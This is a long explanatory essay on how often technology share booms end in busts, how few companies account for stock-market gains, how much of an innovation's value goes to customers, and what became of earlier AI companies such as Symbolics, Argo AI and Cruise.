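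A business that fails its first investors can be profitable for whoever buys it out of bankruptcy. Suppose a company borrows $600 million at 10% interest, raises $400 million from shareholders and builds a $1 billion network. After running costs, the network earns $40 million a year, less than the $60 million the company owes in interest, and the company goes bankrupt. A new owner buys the network for $200 million, free of the old debt. The lenders receive that $200 million, a third of what they were owed, and the shareholders lose their entire investment. For the new owner, the same $40 million is a return of 20% a year. The new owner can also afford to charge less than competitors that still have loans to repay, which may push them into bankruptcy too.

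WorldCom changed its name to MCI and came out of bankruptcy in 2004 with debts of less than $6 billion. Verizon bought it for about $8.5 billion in 2006. ST Telemedia, owned by the Singapore government's investment fund, paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing in 2003. Despite the low purchase price, Global Crossing kept losing money for years, and ST Telemedia had to lend it more. But internet companies and their users benefited from cheap capacity for much longer.

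Shareholders in surviving companies could lose heavily here too. Level 3, another builder of long-distance networks, avoided bankruptcy and bought Global Crossing in 2011. Level 3's shares had peaked in March 2000 at about $130, equivalent to $1,950 after the company later combined every 15 shares into one. CenturyLink agreed to buy Level 3 in 2016 for about $67 a share, 97% below the peak.

### Why the aftermaths differed

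Debt helps explain why telecoms networks changed hands through bankruptcy while most British railways of the 1840s did not. The British companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so they could cut dividends when profits were disappointing, and their first owners stayed in control. American railways relied more on bonds, which often ruined their first owners. By the 1870s, 40% of those bonds were in default, according to Institutional Investor's review of *Engines That Move Markets*, a history of technology investing by the fund manager Alasdair Nairn.

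The kind of assets companies bought also mattered. A railway line or an undersea cable could stay useful for decades, even if its owner changed. A bicycle company had patents, machines and a brand, which were worth much less once demand fell. Carmakers and radio makers also had few assets that would outlast them, but large producers had such an advantage over small ones that a handful took most of the market.

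### Is it easier to avoid losers than to pick winners?

Nairn concludes that nobody can reliably predict which companies will turn a new technology into profits for shareholders. Looking for them is a "high-reward, low-probability exercise", and avoiding the long-run losers is a more dependable way to beat the market.

Losers are easiest to predict among businesses that a new technology replaces. In the 1840s it was easier to see that railways would take traffic from stagecoaches than to see which railway would prosper. But some companies and executives in a threatened industry adapt. Studebaker had made wagons and carriages for decades before it became a major carmaker, and William Durant ran a large carriage company before founding General Motors.

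Avoiding the losers among the new companies is harder. In the earlier example, an investor put $1 million into each of 100 companies and ended with $87 million. If the investor had avoided half of the 50 that became worthless, the remaining $75 million would have grown to $87 million, a gain of 16%. But if the investor had also rejected the best company, $74 million would have shrunk to $47 million, a loss of 36%. An investor who applies sensible tests can make this mistake. A cautious investor might well have refused to back Henry Ford's third car company, because his first had failed in 1901 and he had left the second after a dispute.

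The warning signs were clearest when they applied to a whole industry. Investors did not need to compare individual companies to see that railway revenue of £30 million by 1850 was implausible, and the conflicting traffic forecasts cast doubt on every company laying long-distance fibre. The sensible response in those cases was to avoid nearly all the shares at the prices on offer, because avoiding only the companies that would go bankrupt was not enough. Someone who had subscribed only to the 21 bicycle makers that lasted beyond 1910 would still have been down by more than half in 1903, before dividends.

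## How often does a technology boom end in a bust?

Researchers who have counted booms found that about half to three-quarters ended in a bust. Their estimates differ mainly because they selected booms differently and allowed prices different lengths of time to fall. The railway, bicycle and dot-com booms can't be used alone to estimate how often busts occur, because people remember them largely for how they ended. Investors who held shares across a whole industry through a bust have often done well in the end.

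### Three counts of booms

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They used a statistical test to look for a rapid rise followed by a decline in the share prices of the companies that brought each innovation to market. They found this pattern for 73% of the innovations, or 37 of the 51 according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*. Most earlier researchers had picked out bubbles from price charts in hindsight, as Alina Sorescu pointed out in INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018).

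The 73% is the share of innovations that had both a boom and a bust. The share of booms that ended in a bust could be higher, since some of the other 14 innovations may never have had a boom. If five of them didn't, then 37 of 46 booms, or 80%, ended in a bust. The sample is also small, so even if the 51 cases were independent of each other, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 60% to 85%.

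Sorescu and colleagues found larger bubbles when an innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when other companies' products made it more useful, as apps make smartphones more useful. AI would probably rank high on all three.

William Gildea reports on nearly 800 technologies over three centuries in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026). Among them he found about 200 booms that needed physical construction. Three in four of these ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The article does not give its criteria for a bust, so the size of the falls is more informative than the number of busts.

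That median covers only the booms that went bust. About 150 of the 200 booms did, and in half of those, or 75, shares fell by 58% or more. So about 38% of all the booms led to a fall that large within three years, assuming that none of the other 50 did. The starting estimate for a new technology should be lower if no boom has begun. About 150 busts among nearly 800 technologies is roughly one in five, although this leaves out busts in industries that built little, such as software.

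Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You selected industries by the rise in their share prices rather than by technology. They studied the 40 episodes since 1928 in which an American industry's shares more than doubled within two years, even relative to the market. In 21 of them, the shares crashed, meaning that they fell by at least 40% at some point in the following two years. The chance of a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50% to about 80% after it had beaten the market by 150%.

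Yet the average return after these 40 rises was not unusually low, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in those that crashed. Even the 21 that eventually crashed kept rising for five or six months, by about another 30% on average, before they fell. An investor who sold as soon as prices had doubled would have avoided some severe losses but missed some large gains. Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, their rise had accelerated and companies had issued more shares.

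| Study | What it counts | Definition of a bust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations, 1825–2000 | A rapid rise and later decline, found by a statistical test | 73% of innovations |
| Warren and Gildea | About 200 booms that needed construction | No threshold given | Three in four booms |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 sharp rises in American industries since 1928 | A fall of at least 40% within two years | 21 of 40, or 53% |

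The two-year limit helps explain why Greenwood and colleagues found fewer busts. The two years start once prices have doubled, so a boom that lasts another three years and then collapses counts as one that did not crash. Health care shares, for example, had doubled by 1978 and kept climbing for about three more years.

Whether a boom counts as ending in a bust can depend on how long a researcher follows it. British canal shares rose by 140% between 1816 and 1824, according to London Business School's *Investing in new industries*, then fell by 70% over the next quarter of a century. An investor who bought in 1816 and held throughout lost 28%, before dividends. The canals worked as intended, but their shares fell because railways were better and took their traffic.

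### Deutsche Bank's warning signals

The Deutsche Bank Research Institute published another long comparison around the start of December 2026, as Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026) reported. It covers 19 technologies, from railways and electricity to semiconductors. The analysts looked for signals that a share boom might have peaked. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists five of these signals. One uses the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years.

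| Signal | Present for AI? |
|---|---|
| The industry's leading shares have doubled in two years | Yes |
| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period | Yes |
| The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio is over 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| An index weighted by company size has beaten an equally weighted one by 25% in two years | No |
| The number of leading shares has doubled in three years | No |

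In earlier cycles with three signals, shares fell by a median of 67% from peak to trough. This figure does not show how likely a fall is or how much prices might rise first. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, reported that the analysts themselves wrote that history does not necessarily point to an imminent slump. The median is based on at most 19 cycles, and probably on only a handful.

The first two signals resemble the rule that Greenwood and colleagues used, but they require a smaller margin over the market. The last signal, the number of new listings, may be a poor guide to AI. Many bicycle companies of the 1890s sold shares to the public, while many AI companies have raised very large sums privately. A small number of new listings may therefore reflect a change in how companies raise money rather than a drop in investors' enthusiasm.

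The bank also found that the shares of seven computing technologies typically beat the market by 10% to 28% a year in the five years after take-off, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank*. Their lead peaked after about 5.4 years, and they lost about half of it between the fifth and tenth years. Shares that beat the market by 15% a year for five years roughly double relative to it. If they then lose half of that gain, someone who bought at the start is still about 50% ahead of the market, while someone who bought at the end of the fifth year is about 25% behind.

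Deutsche Bank dates the take-off of AI from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would put the peak in spring 2028 if AI shares follow the earlier pattern. They ran ahead of that pattern for most of the first three and a half years, until a recent fall brought them back towards it. The predicted date is imprecise because it rests on only seven technologies. Computing shares of many kinds peaked together in 2000, so the seven may amount to only a few separate cases. A different starting point for AI would also move the predicted peak.

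Past shakeouts usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of funding, and the bank's analysts thought neither was likely soon. Econofact, a publication by economists on policy questions, describes how funding ran out for American railways in the 19th century. The railway companies borrowed heavily until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, causing a large New York bank to fail, and the panic of 1873 followed. AI companies also depend on outside money, much of it debt, as Warren and Gildea note, but unlike companies in past busts, they have so far not built ahead of demand from paying customers.

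The analysts found few bankruptcies or forced sales among AI companies and suggested that the cycle may still be at a fairly early stage. This is weak reassurance because companies usually fail after their share prices fall, as many dot-coms did. Economists at the European Central Bank warned in August 2026 that AI shares could fall severely whether or not speculation had driven them up, according to InvestmentNews' *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026).

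A fall in AI shares would affect a large part of the market, because they make up about 30% of the value of the 100 largest American companies, down from 37% in 2025. Only railways have ever accounted for more, at almost 80%, when the economy was much less diverse.

### Which booms the lists leave out

Researchers can identify "major" innovations only in hindsight, so a list of them leaves out technologies that excited investors and came to little. Around 2000, many people expected hydrogen fuel cells to replace petrol engines. Shares in Ballard Power, a Canadian company that led the field, lost more than 90% of their value between March 2000 and the end of 2002, and few cars run on hydrogen today. Leaving out such cases makes the bust rate look too low, since investors rarely keep paying high prices for a technology that fails.

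Lists of famous bubbles tend to omit booms that level off, or in which companies' earnings slowly catch up with their share prices, so they make busts look more common than they are.

Suppose that 100 technologies set off share-price booms:

| | Booms | Ended in a bust | Ended quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology became important | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Technology came to nothing | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **20** |

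In a hypothetical set of 100 technology booms, 80 end in a bust, so the true bust rate is 80%. A researcher who studies only the important technologies gets 70%. Another, who collects famous bubbles and finds all 80 busts but only five of the quiet endings, gets 94%. If a third researcher adds 100 useful inventions that never caused a boom, they could correctly report that 80 of 200 technologies, or 40%, had a bust. The 40% figure would badly mislead anyone who applied it to a technology already in a boom.

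Selecting well-known cases can also raise the estimate in a sample of major innovations. INFORMS reports that bubbles were more likely for better-known innovations, which are also the most likely to appear on a list. So 73% may be too high for useful innovations in general. It may also be too low for technologies that have already set off a boom.

Many samples also include only technologies that visibly affected the stock market. Ninety One's *Capital Market Assumptions April 2026* (2026), a set of forecasts by an asset manager, examines revolutions whose effect was "sufficiently visible in listed equity markets". This restriction is sensible for estimating share returns, but it excludes technologies that private companies developed and those that were only a small part of a large company's business.

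Hindsight distorts estimates of returns more than it distorts bust rates. Sorescu and colleagues found that shares in the innovating companies beat the market from the beginning of the bubble to its end, even after the decline, which they take as evidence that the innovations added value. But an investor at the beginning did not know which innovations would later qualify as major, and anyone who also bought into technologies that never did, such as fuel cells, would have done worse. The companies also raised new equity in proportion to the size of the bubble, so some of the gain may have come from people who bought near the top.

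These problems affect Greenwood and colleagues' count the least of the three, because their rule identifies booms by price alone, whatever happened afterwards. But the rule covers whole industries, so it misses booms in many smaller technologies. A boom in fuel cells, for example, may barely move an index of all electrical equipment makers. The rule also picks up price rises that have little to do with technology, such as those in mining. Omitting failed technologies matters less for AI than for an untried invention, because AI already has paying customers.

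### Long-run returns after a bust

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton offer contrary evidence in UBS's March 2026 yearbook of investment returns. American technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the previous 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the whole American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026). At those rates, $1,000 grows to about $46,000 in technology and $16,000 in the market. Even someone who bought technology shares at the peak in March 2000 was ahead of the market by the end of 2025.

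Early investors can make money even if technology booms often end in busts. According to London Business School, an index of American technology shares rose ninefold in the second half of the 1990s and then fell by 82%. An investment of $1,000 before the rise would have been worth $9,000 at the peak and $1,620 at the bottom, which is still a gain of 62%.

Few people who bought dot-com shares in 1999 earned the return on the whole technology sector, which also included Microsoft and, later, Google. Newly listed companies have usually done worse than older ones. Dimson and colleagues tested this on British shares from 1980 to 2015, sorting them each year by how long ago they had listed. An investor who always held companies listed for more than 20 years ended with almost three times as much as one who always held those listed for three years or less. The only exception to this pattern was around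 the dot-com boom and bust.

Railways are the yearbook's other example. They made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and make up about 1% now, yet their shares have beaten the market over the whole period. An industry's share of the market can shrink while its investors do well, because other industries list new companies and because dividends go to shareholders instead of adding to a company's value. Railway investors had to be very patient, though, as cars, lorries and airlines took much of the traffic, and the collapse of Penn Central in 1970 was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Railway shares later recovered as productivity rose.

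The railway result is weak evidence about what happens after a boom because its data start in 1900, when the great railway booms were over and many of the original investors had already lost their money. It is better evidence that investors can become too pessimistic about an old industry. Dimson and colleagues conclude that investors "should shun neither new nor old industries", since they can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

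A recent rise in an industry's shares is a poor reason to expect a fall the following year. Dimson and colleagues ranked American industries by their returns each year from 1900 to 2014. Before dealing costs, always buying the previous year's best fifth produced 870 times as much money as always buying the worst fifth, a difference of about 6% a year. High prices relative to assets and dividends were a better warning. Industries with such prices, which tended to be the newer ones, returned less than cheap ones in both Britain and the United States. Neither pattern was reliable enough to time a bust, since strategies based on them failed in about one year in three.

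## How few companies take the gains, and how much goes to customers?

A few very large gains can outweigh many losses in the whole American stock market, as they can in a single industry. Over the past century, fewer than 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's gains beyond the interest on safe government debt. Customers have probably gained much more from new technology than shareholders have.

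### Most shares do worse than Treasury bills

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, calculated the return on 29,754 American stocks from 1926 to 2025, including those of companies that failed. The calculation assumes an investor bought each stock when it first appeared in the CRSP data, reinvested all dividends and held it until it left the exchange or the period ended. The average return was 30,621%, but the median was −6.9%. Half of all stocks stayed on the exchange for less than seven years, according to Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom*.

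A dollar invested in the whole market in 1926 grew to $15,041, while a dollar in one-month Treasury bills, which are short loans to the US government, grew to $25.34. Yet only 41.17% of individual shares beat Treasury bills over the months they traded, and 27.6% beat the market. In an earlier study that ended in 2016, the proportion of shares beating Treasury bills was 42.6%. Among companies, rather than individual shares, 40.87% made their shareholders more money in dollars than Treasury bills would have.

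The earlier study, *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018), also sorted shares by what had happened to them by the end of 2016.

| Fate | Shares | Median lifetime return | Beat Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still trading | 4,138 | 65% | 60.1% |
| Merged, exchanged or liquidated | 12,560 | 103% | 63.0% |
| Removed by the exchange | 9,187 | −92% | 6.8% |
| **All, including 82 with no recorded reason** | **25,967** | **−2%** | **42.6%** |

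Survivorship bias gives the false impression that most shares beat Treasury bills when only the shares still trading are counted. But among the shares that no longer trade, the typical one in the group made up largely of acquired companies did better than the typical survivor.

More recent listings have done worse. Of the shares that first appeared between 1947 and 1956, 87% beat Treasury bills, compared with 37% of those that first appeared between 1997 and 2006. The median share in the later group had lost 46% by the time it left the exchange or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. Bessembinder thinks this is probably because younger and less profitable companies began to go public.

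### What "wealth created" means

Percentage returns treat a tiny company and a giant alike, so Bessembinder also measured gains in dollars. For each month:

wealth created = company's value at the start × (return on its shares − return on Treasury bills)

If a company worth $100 billion returns 3% in a month when Treasury bills return 0.3%, it creates $2.7 billion of wealth for its shareholders. If its shares lose 2% instead, it destroys $2.3 billion. Bessembinder carried each month's result forward to the end of 2025 at the Treasury bill rate and added up the totals.

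By this measure, a company can go bankrupt and still rank among those that created the most wealth. General Motors shares left the exchange in June 2009 at 61 cents, down from $93 less than ten years earlier, and people who bought at $93 lost almost everything. But the company had paid more than $64 billion in dividends over the decades. With those included, the 2018 study calculated that it had created $425 billion of wealth, the eighth-largest total of any company.

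The measure starts when a company's shares begin trading publicly, so it leaves out what founders and venture investors gained before then. For example, it excludes the about $100 billion that Facebook was already worth when it listed in 2012.

The 29,081 companies behind the shares created a net $90.96 trillion in wealth. The top 46 account for half of that, and the top 1,082, or 3.72%, account for all of it. Another 10,802 companies also created wealth, but their gains only offset the $10.67 trillion that the remaining 17,197 destroyed. If we count only the companies that created wealth, the top 1,082 made about 90% of the gains, so saying that 4% of companies made all the money slightly overstates how unequal the gains were.

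The pattern also holds globally. Bessembinder studied about 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020 and found that 2.4% of companies accounted for all of the net wealth created, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*

### Are fewer companies taking the gains?

| Period | Net wealth created | Companies that account for half | As a share of all companies |
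|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | $42.61 trillion | 89 | 0.35% |
| 2017–2025 | $48.36 trillion | 13 | 0.17% |
| 1926–2025 | $90.96 trillion | 46 | 0.16% |

The 2018 study gave different figures for the first period, $34.82 trillion and 90 companies. The newer total is about 22% higher. Treasury bills earned roughly that much over the following nine years, so the increase appears to come from stating the same gains in end-2025 values.

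The gains have gone to fewer companies since 2017. The top 30 companies account for 61% of the wealth created from 2017 to 2025, compared with 31% for the top 30 of the previous 91 years. Nvidia accounts for 9.3% of the recent gains, while the oil company Exxon Mobil, the leader up to 2016, accounted for 2.9% of the gains in the earlier period. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon together created more than a fifth of the wealth of the whole century.

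Part of this change comes from how the periods are divided. Over 91 years, the leaders change several times, which spreads the gains among more companies than in any nine-year period. The market has also grown so much that the last nine years produced more than half of the century's wealth in dollars, so recent winners dominate the list. And the count stops at the end of 2025, before Nvidia's shares fell in 2026.

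Winners can lose their position quickly. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that most of the companies that destroyed the most wealth over the century were technology companies that investors had once been enthusiastic about. They include WorldCom and the telephone equipment maker Lucent, both of which would have looked like great successes at the end of 1999. A newer example is the electric carmaker Rivian, which cost its shareholders $85.8 billion between its listing in November 2021 and the end of 2025.

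Bessembinder does not predict whether the trend will continue. The financial journalist Robin Powell reports that Bessembinder ends the 2026 study by asking whether AI will strengthen "winner take all" outcomes or let a larger number of specialised companies do well.

### How compounding alone produces a few big winners

Suppose that each year a share is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.6 or by 0.5. The average result after one year is 1.05, a gain of 5%. After ten years:

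average value of $1 = 1.05^10 ≈ $1.63

median value of $1 = (1.6 × 0.5)^5 = 0.8^5 ≈ $0.33

After ten years, the average holding is up 63%, but the median holding is down 67%. A good year and a bad year together turn $1 into 80 cents, so a holding with five of each loses about two-thirds of its value. A holding needs at least six good years out of ten to break even, and the chance of that is 38%.

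If an investor puts $1 into each of 1,024 such companies and the results match the odds exactly, they look like this:

| Good years out of ten | Companies | Final value of each $1 | Final value together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $110 | $110 |
| 9 | 10 | $34.36 | $344 |
| 8 | 45 | $10.74 | $483 |
| 7 | 120 | $3.36 | $403 |
| 6 | 210 | $1.05 | $220 |
| 5 or fewer | 638 | $0.33 or less | $108 |
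| **Total** | **1,024** | | **$1,668** |

The investor makes a profit of $644, and the best 32 companies, about 3%, account for all of it. That is close to the 3.72% in the real stock market, even though every company in the example had the same prospects. The match is partly a coincidence, since real companies differ in size and trade for different lengths of time. But the example shows that a few very large winners can appear without any difference in management, products or strategy.

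The swings in the example are large but plausible. Their standard deviation is 55% a year, compared with about 63% implied by the monthly returns on individual shares in the 2018 study. Bessembinder ran a similar simulation with monthly returns that followed a bell curve. When these varied about as much as real ones, the simulated ten-year returns were even more skewed than the actual ones. This may be because the simulation assumed that each month's return was independent of the last and that no company ever left the exchange.

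The real winners may have had more than luck. A company with better products should have more good years than its competitors, and compounding would magnify that advantage too. A list of winners looks much the same whether skill or luck produced it, so we can't tell from its shape how much skill was involved.

Companies that last also gain more from compounding. The tobacco company Altria had the highest total return of the century, turning $1 into $4.4 million. It returned 16.5% a year, a rate many companies have beaten over shorter periods. Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, came second, returning 14.0% a year and turning $1 into about $502,000. Altria's extra 2.5 percentage points a year produced almost nine times as much money over 100 years.

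### Buying one company, ten or the whole market

An investor who buys one of the 1,024 companies has a 38% chance of at least breaking even and a 5.5% chance of owning one that grows more than tenfold. Buying ten in equal amounts raises those chances to about 56% and 43%. Someone who buys all 1,024 can expect a gain close to 63%.

The average gain is 63% in all three cases, but buying more companies brings the typical result closer to that average.

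Bessembinder found the same effect in real shares by drawing 20,000 random portfolios of each size. These are the results over ten years:

| Shares held | Median gain | Beat Treasury bills | Beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 48% | 29% |
| 5 | 124% | 72% | 41% |
| 25 | 140% | 87% | 45% |
| 100 | 138% | 93% | 48% |

The simulation picked new shares every month. Single shares bought and kept for up to ten years had a lower median gain, 16%, but 49.5% of them beat Treasury bills and 37% beat the market. Even the random portfolios of 100 shares trailed the market slightly more than half the time, before fees. A fund manager who holds a few dozen shares will therefore usually trail the market, even without making mistakes, because the fund will miss some of the biggest winners.

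People tend to underestimate this effect. Holding one random share at a time for 90 years beat the market in only 4% of the simulations. When Bessembinder asked other finance professors to guess that figure, they said more than 50%, according to Powell.

Large companies are safer than small ones. Among the largest tenth of companies at the start of a decade, 70.5% beat Treasury bills over the next ten years, compared with 36.6% of the smallest tenth. But only 44.7% of the largest beat the market.

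The chance of owning one of the biggest winners is also higher than 4%, because winners stay listed longer. The 1,092 companies that accounted for all the gains up to 2016 made up 4.3% of all companies but 13.8% of the monthly records. Someone who picked a stock at random in a typical month therefore had about a one in seven chance of picking one of these companies, although it might already have made most of its gains.

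An investor who can recognise winners in advance has much to gain from buying only a few companies. But Bessembinder said in *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) that there is "a big distinction between identifying these stocks looking back and identifying them going forward".

Owning many companies protects much less against a bust that hits all of them at once. The 1,024 companies in the example rise and fall independently, but dot-com shares collapsed together, and AI shares could do the same. Even owning the whole market offers only partial protection. In May 2026 the ten largest American companies made up about 25% of a leading index of world shares, and many of the market's winners depended on AI spending, according to Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* (2026).

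### How much of an innovation's value do companies keep?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value their innovations create for society. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices and better products. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a company earns from an innovation above the normal return on the money invested.

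Nordhaus compared productivity with prices and profits in the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than adding up the value of individual inventions. When companies learn to produce something more cheaply, they can keep the savings as profit or pass them on by charging less. If they had usually kept the savings, profits would have risen along with productivity. Instead, they passed on nearly all of the savings through lower prices.

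The estimate has two parts. Innovators at first keep about 7% of the value of an innovation, and competition then erodes those extra profits by about 20% a year. Customers continue to benefit long after the extra profits have gone. If α is the share that innovators keep at first, λ the rate at which it erodes and ρ the rate at which we discount future benefits, then:

share kept = α × ρ / (ρ + λ)

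With a discount rate of 9%, this gives 7% × 9/29, or about 2.2%.

Nordhaus's figure counts only the profit left after wages, materials and a normal return on capital. If a company invests $1 billion, its investors could have earned 8% elsewhere, and it makes a profit of $100 million a year, only $20 million of that counts. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, misreads the figure as meaning that society pays only $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, when customers also pay for everything Nordhaus excluded.

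This also explains how Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate can be consistent with Bessembinder's $91 trillion of shareholder wealth. Bessembinder compares shares with Treasury bills, so that total includes the ordinary reward for the risk of owning shares, which Nordhaus leaves out. A small percentage can also be a large sum. If an innovation is worth $10 trillion to society, 2.2% of that is $220 billion.

Other evidence suggests that extra profits are small. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, American companies outside finance earned an average after-tax return of 5.9% a year on their capital over four decades, close to what that capital cost them.

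The 2.2% is a rough estimate because it depends heavily on how fast extra profits disappear, which is hard to measure. Productivity also grows because of publicly funded research and ideas that nobody owns, so a company may keep more than 2.2% of the value of its own inventions. The data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became highly profitable. The figure is also an average over the whole economy, so a few innovators may keep far more while most keep nothing.

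Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, argued that dot-com investors had overlooked how quickly profits from innovation disappear. Alchemists hoped to get rich by turning common metals into gold, but a cheap way to do it would have made gold common too, and its price would have collapsed. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would be enormously useful, but many wrongly assumed that the companies providing it would keep much of the value.

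### When competition passes gains to customers

Suppose every company in an industry makes a product for $10, including a normal profit, and sells it for $10. One company then finds a way to make it for $6. At first it can charge $9.99, take all the customers and keep almost $4 on each sale. When a competitor learns to make the product for $6.50, the first company has to cut its price to about $6.50 and keeps only about 50 cents. Once several companies can make it for $6, the price falls to $6 and customers get the whole $4 saving. People who would not have paid $10 also benefit, because they can now buy the product for $6.

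Patents can delay this process by making it illegal to copy an invention. They work especially well for drugs, because a competitor often cannot make the same medicine without using the patented chemical. But patents expire, and they offer less protection when competitors can solve the same problem in a different way. Weather forecasting is extremely valuable too, but much of the knowledge behind it is public, so forecasters keep little of the value.

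When a product has network effects, competitors may be able to copy it without attracting its users, so a company like eBay can charge more than its costs for years. This protection is weaker when people can easily use several services at once, such as drivers who work for two taxi apps.

A scarce input can also keep gains from customers, but the profit may go to whoever supplies the input rather than to the company that makes the final product. If ten software companies need a chip that only one manufacturer can make, they will bid against each other until the manufacturer receives most of the profit they expected to earn. If the scarce input is skilled engineers, much of the profit goes to them as higher pay. These gains last only as long as the shortage. In the telecoms boom, companies laid so much fibre that the price of network capacity collapsed, and internet users benefited.

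## What became of earlier AI companies?

Larger companies absorbed most of the well-known AI companies that have disappeared since the 1980s, either by buying them or by hiring their key staff. Shareholders' results varied widely, even within the same company. Some early investors more than doubled their money, while later owners sometimes lost nearly everything.

### Lisp machines and expert systems

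AI first attracted large commercial investment in the 1980s, mostly for expert systems, programs that follow rules supplied by human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that orders for its computers included all the necessary parts, and estimated that XCON saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Programmers wrote many expert systems in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on most computers of the time.

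Former members of MIT's AI laboratory founded Symbolics in 1980 to sell computers designed for Lisp. The machines typically cost $50,000 to $150,000, and programmers admired their software for decades. By the mid-1980s, Symbolics had annual sales of roughly $100 million. But ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems soon ran Lisp well enough at a fraction of the price. Sun was also larger, an advantage Klepper described among carmakers.

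Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Two years later a finance company bought its assets for about $535,000 and shareholders got nothing, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies by the Chinese publication Dongcha Beating. Its closest competitor, Lisp Machine Inc., had gone bankrupt in 1987. Texas Instruments and Xerox also made Lisp machines, but they had other businesses and stopped making the machines.

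Companies that sold only software lasted longer, partly because they could move their programs to cheaper computers. Of the four best-known expert-system companies, Teknowledge merged with a factory automation company in 1989, Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, eGain bought Inference in 2000, and IntelliCorp filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Banks and insurers still use software descended from expert systems, though the technology was much less successful than investors had hoped.

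Interest in the whole field collapsed along with these companies. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Huxiu describes this as the only time money and people left AI together. In later busts, investors mostly moved their money from one kind of AI to another.

### Self-driving cars and computer vision

In 2016 Ford said it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. A year later General Motors promised driverless taxis in several cities by 2019. Dongcha Beating collected 95 dated promises about self-driving, of which six had come true by late 2026. Elon Musk made a large share of the 95, so the record partly reflects one unusually optimistic person.

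Investors funded 35 self-driving companies in the database between 2016 and 2021. Cruise received 23% of the money, the largest share. Ford and Volkswagen backed another leading company, Argo AI, which was worth more than $7 billion when Volkswagen invested in 2020. They closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Both carmakers hired some of Argo's engineers, so they partly absorbed the company even though it closed.

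Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, made money for people who sold early. GM bought it in 2016 for about $1 billion, according to press reports, which made its founders rich. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put in $900 million in 2018 and sold its stake to GM for $2.1 billion in March 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024 and absorbed the remaining technical work. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion, and GM's shareholders bore most of the loss.

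Funding for self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then rose to $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, all in 2025 dollars. A company that ran out of cash in 2023 therefore faced much the same problem as a dot-com in 2001, even if its technology was promising. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, received 68% of the funding between 2024 and 2026, and the top three companies received 79%.

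Huxiu compares the first wave of funding to an expensive audition that taught investors which companies to back in the second. That is plausible, but much of Waymo's money came from its parent company, Alphabet, so the 68% doesn't only reflect the judgment of outside investors. Having a rich parent doesn't explain Waymo's survival either, since Argo and Cruise had rich parents too. Alphabet was willing to keep paying for longer, and Waymo's cars had a better safety record than Cruise's. Stock market investors could buy into Waymo only through Alphabet, whose value depended mostly on advertising.

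Computer-vision companies, which make software that recognises faces and objects, had a similar bust but did not recover. Their funding peaked in 2020 and averaged 67% less over the next two years. SenseTime, the leading Chinese company, survived, but its market value fell 83% from its highest close.

### How licence-and-hire deals work

Since 2024 large technology companies have often hired a start-up's founders and best engineers without buying the start-up. The large company also pays for a licence to the start-up's technology, and the start-up can use that fee to pay its investors. The start-up keeps its name, its remaining staff and the right to license its technology to others.

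Microsoft paid Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, about $650 million in March 2024 and hired its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff. That August, Google paid Character.ai about $2.7 billion and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer. Nvidia spent about $26.9 billion on three such deals between September 2025 and August 2026, most of it on the chip designer Groq. Meta made a similar deal in 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

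Huxiu says these deals do not need a merger review, which helps explain their popularity. But Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, although it allowed the deal.

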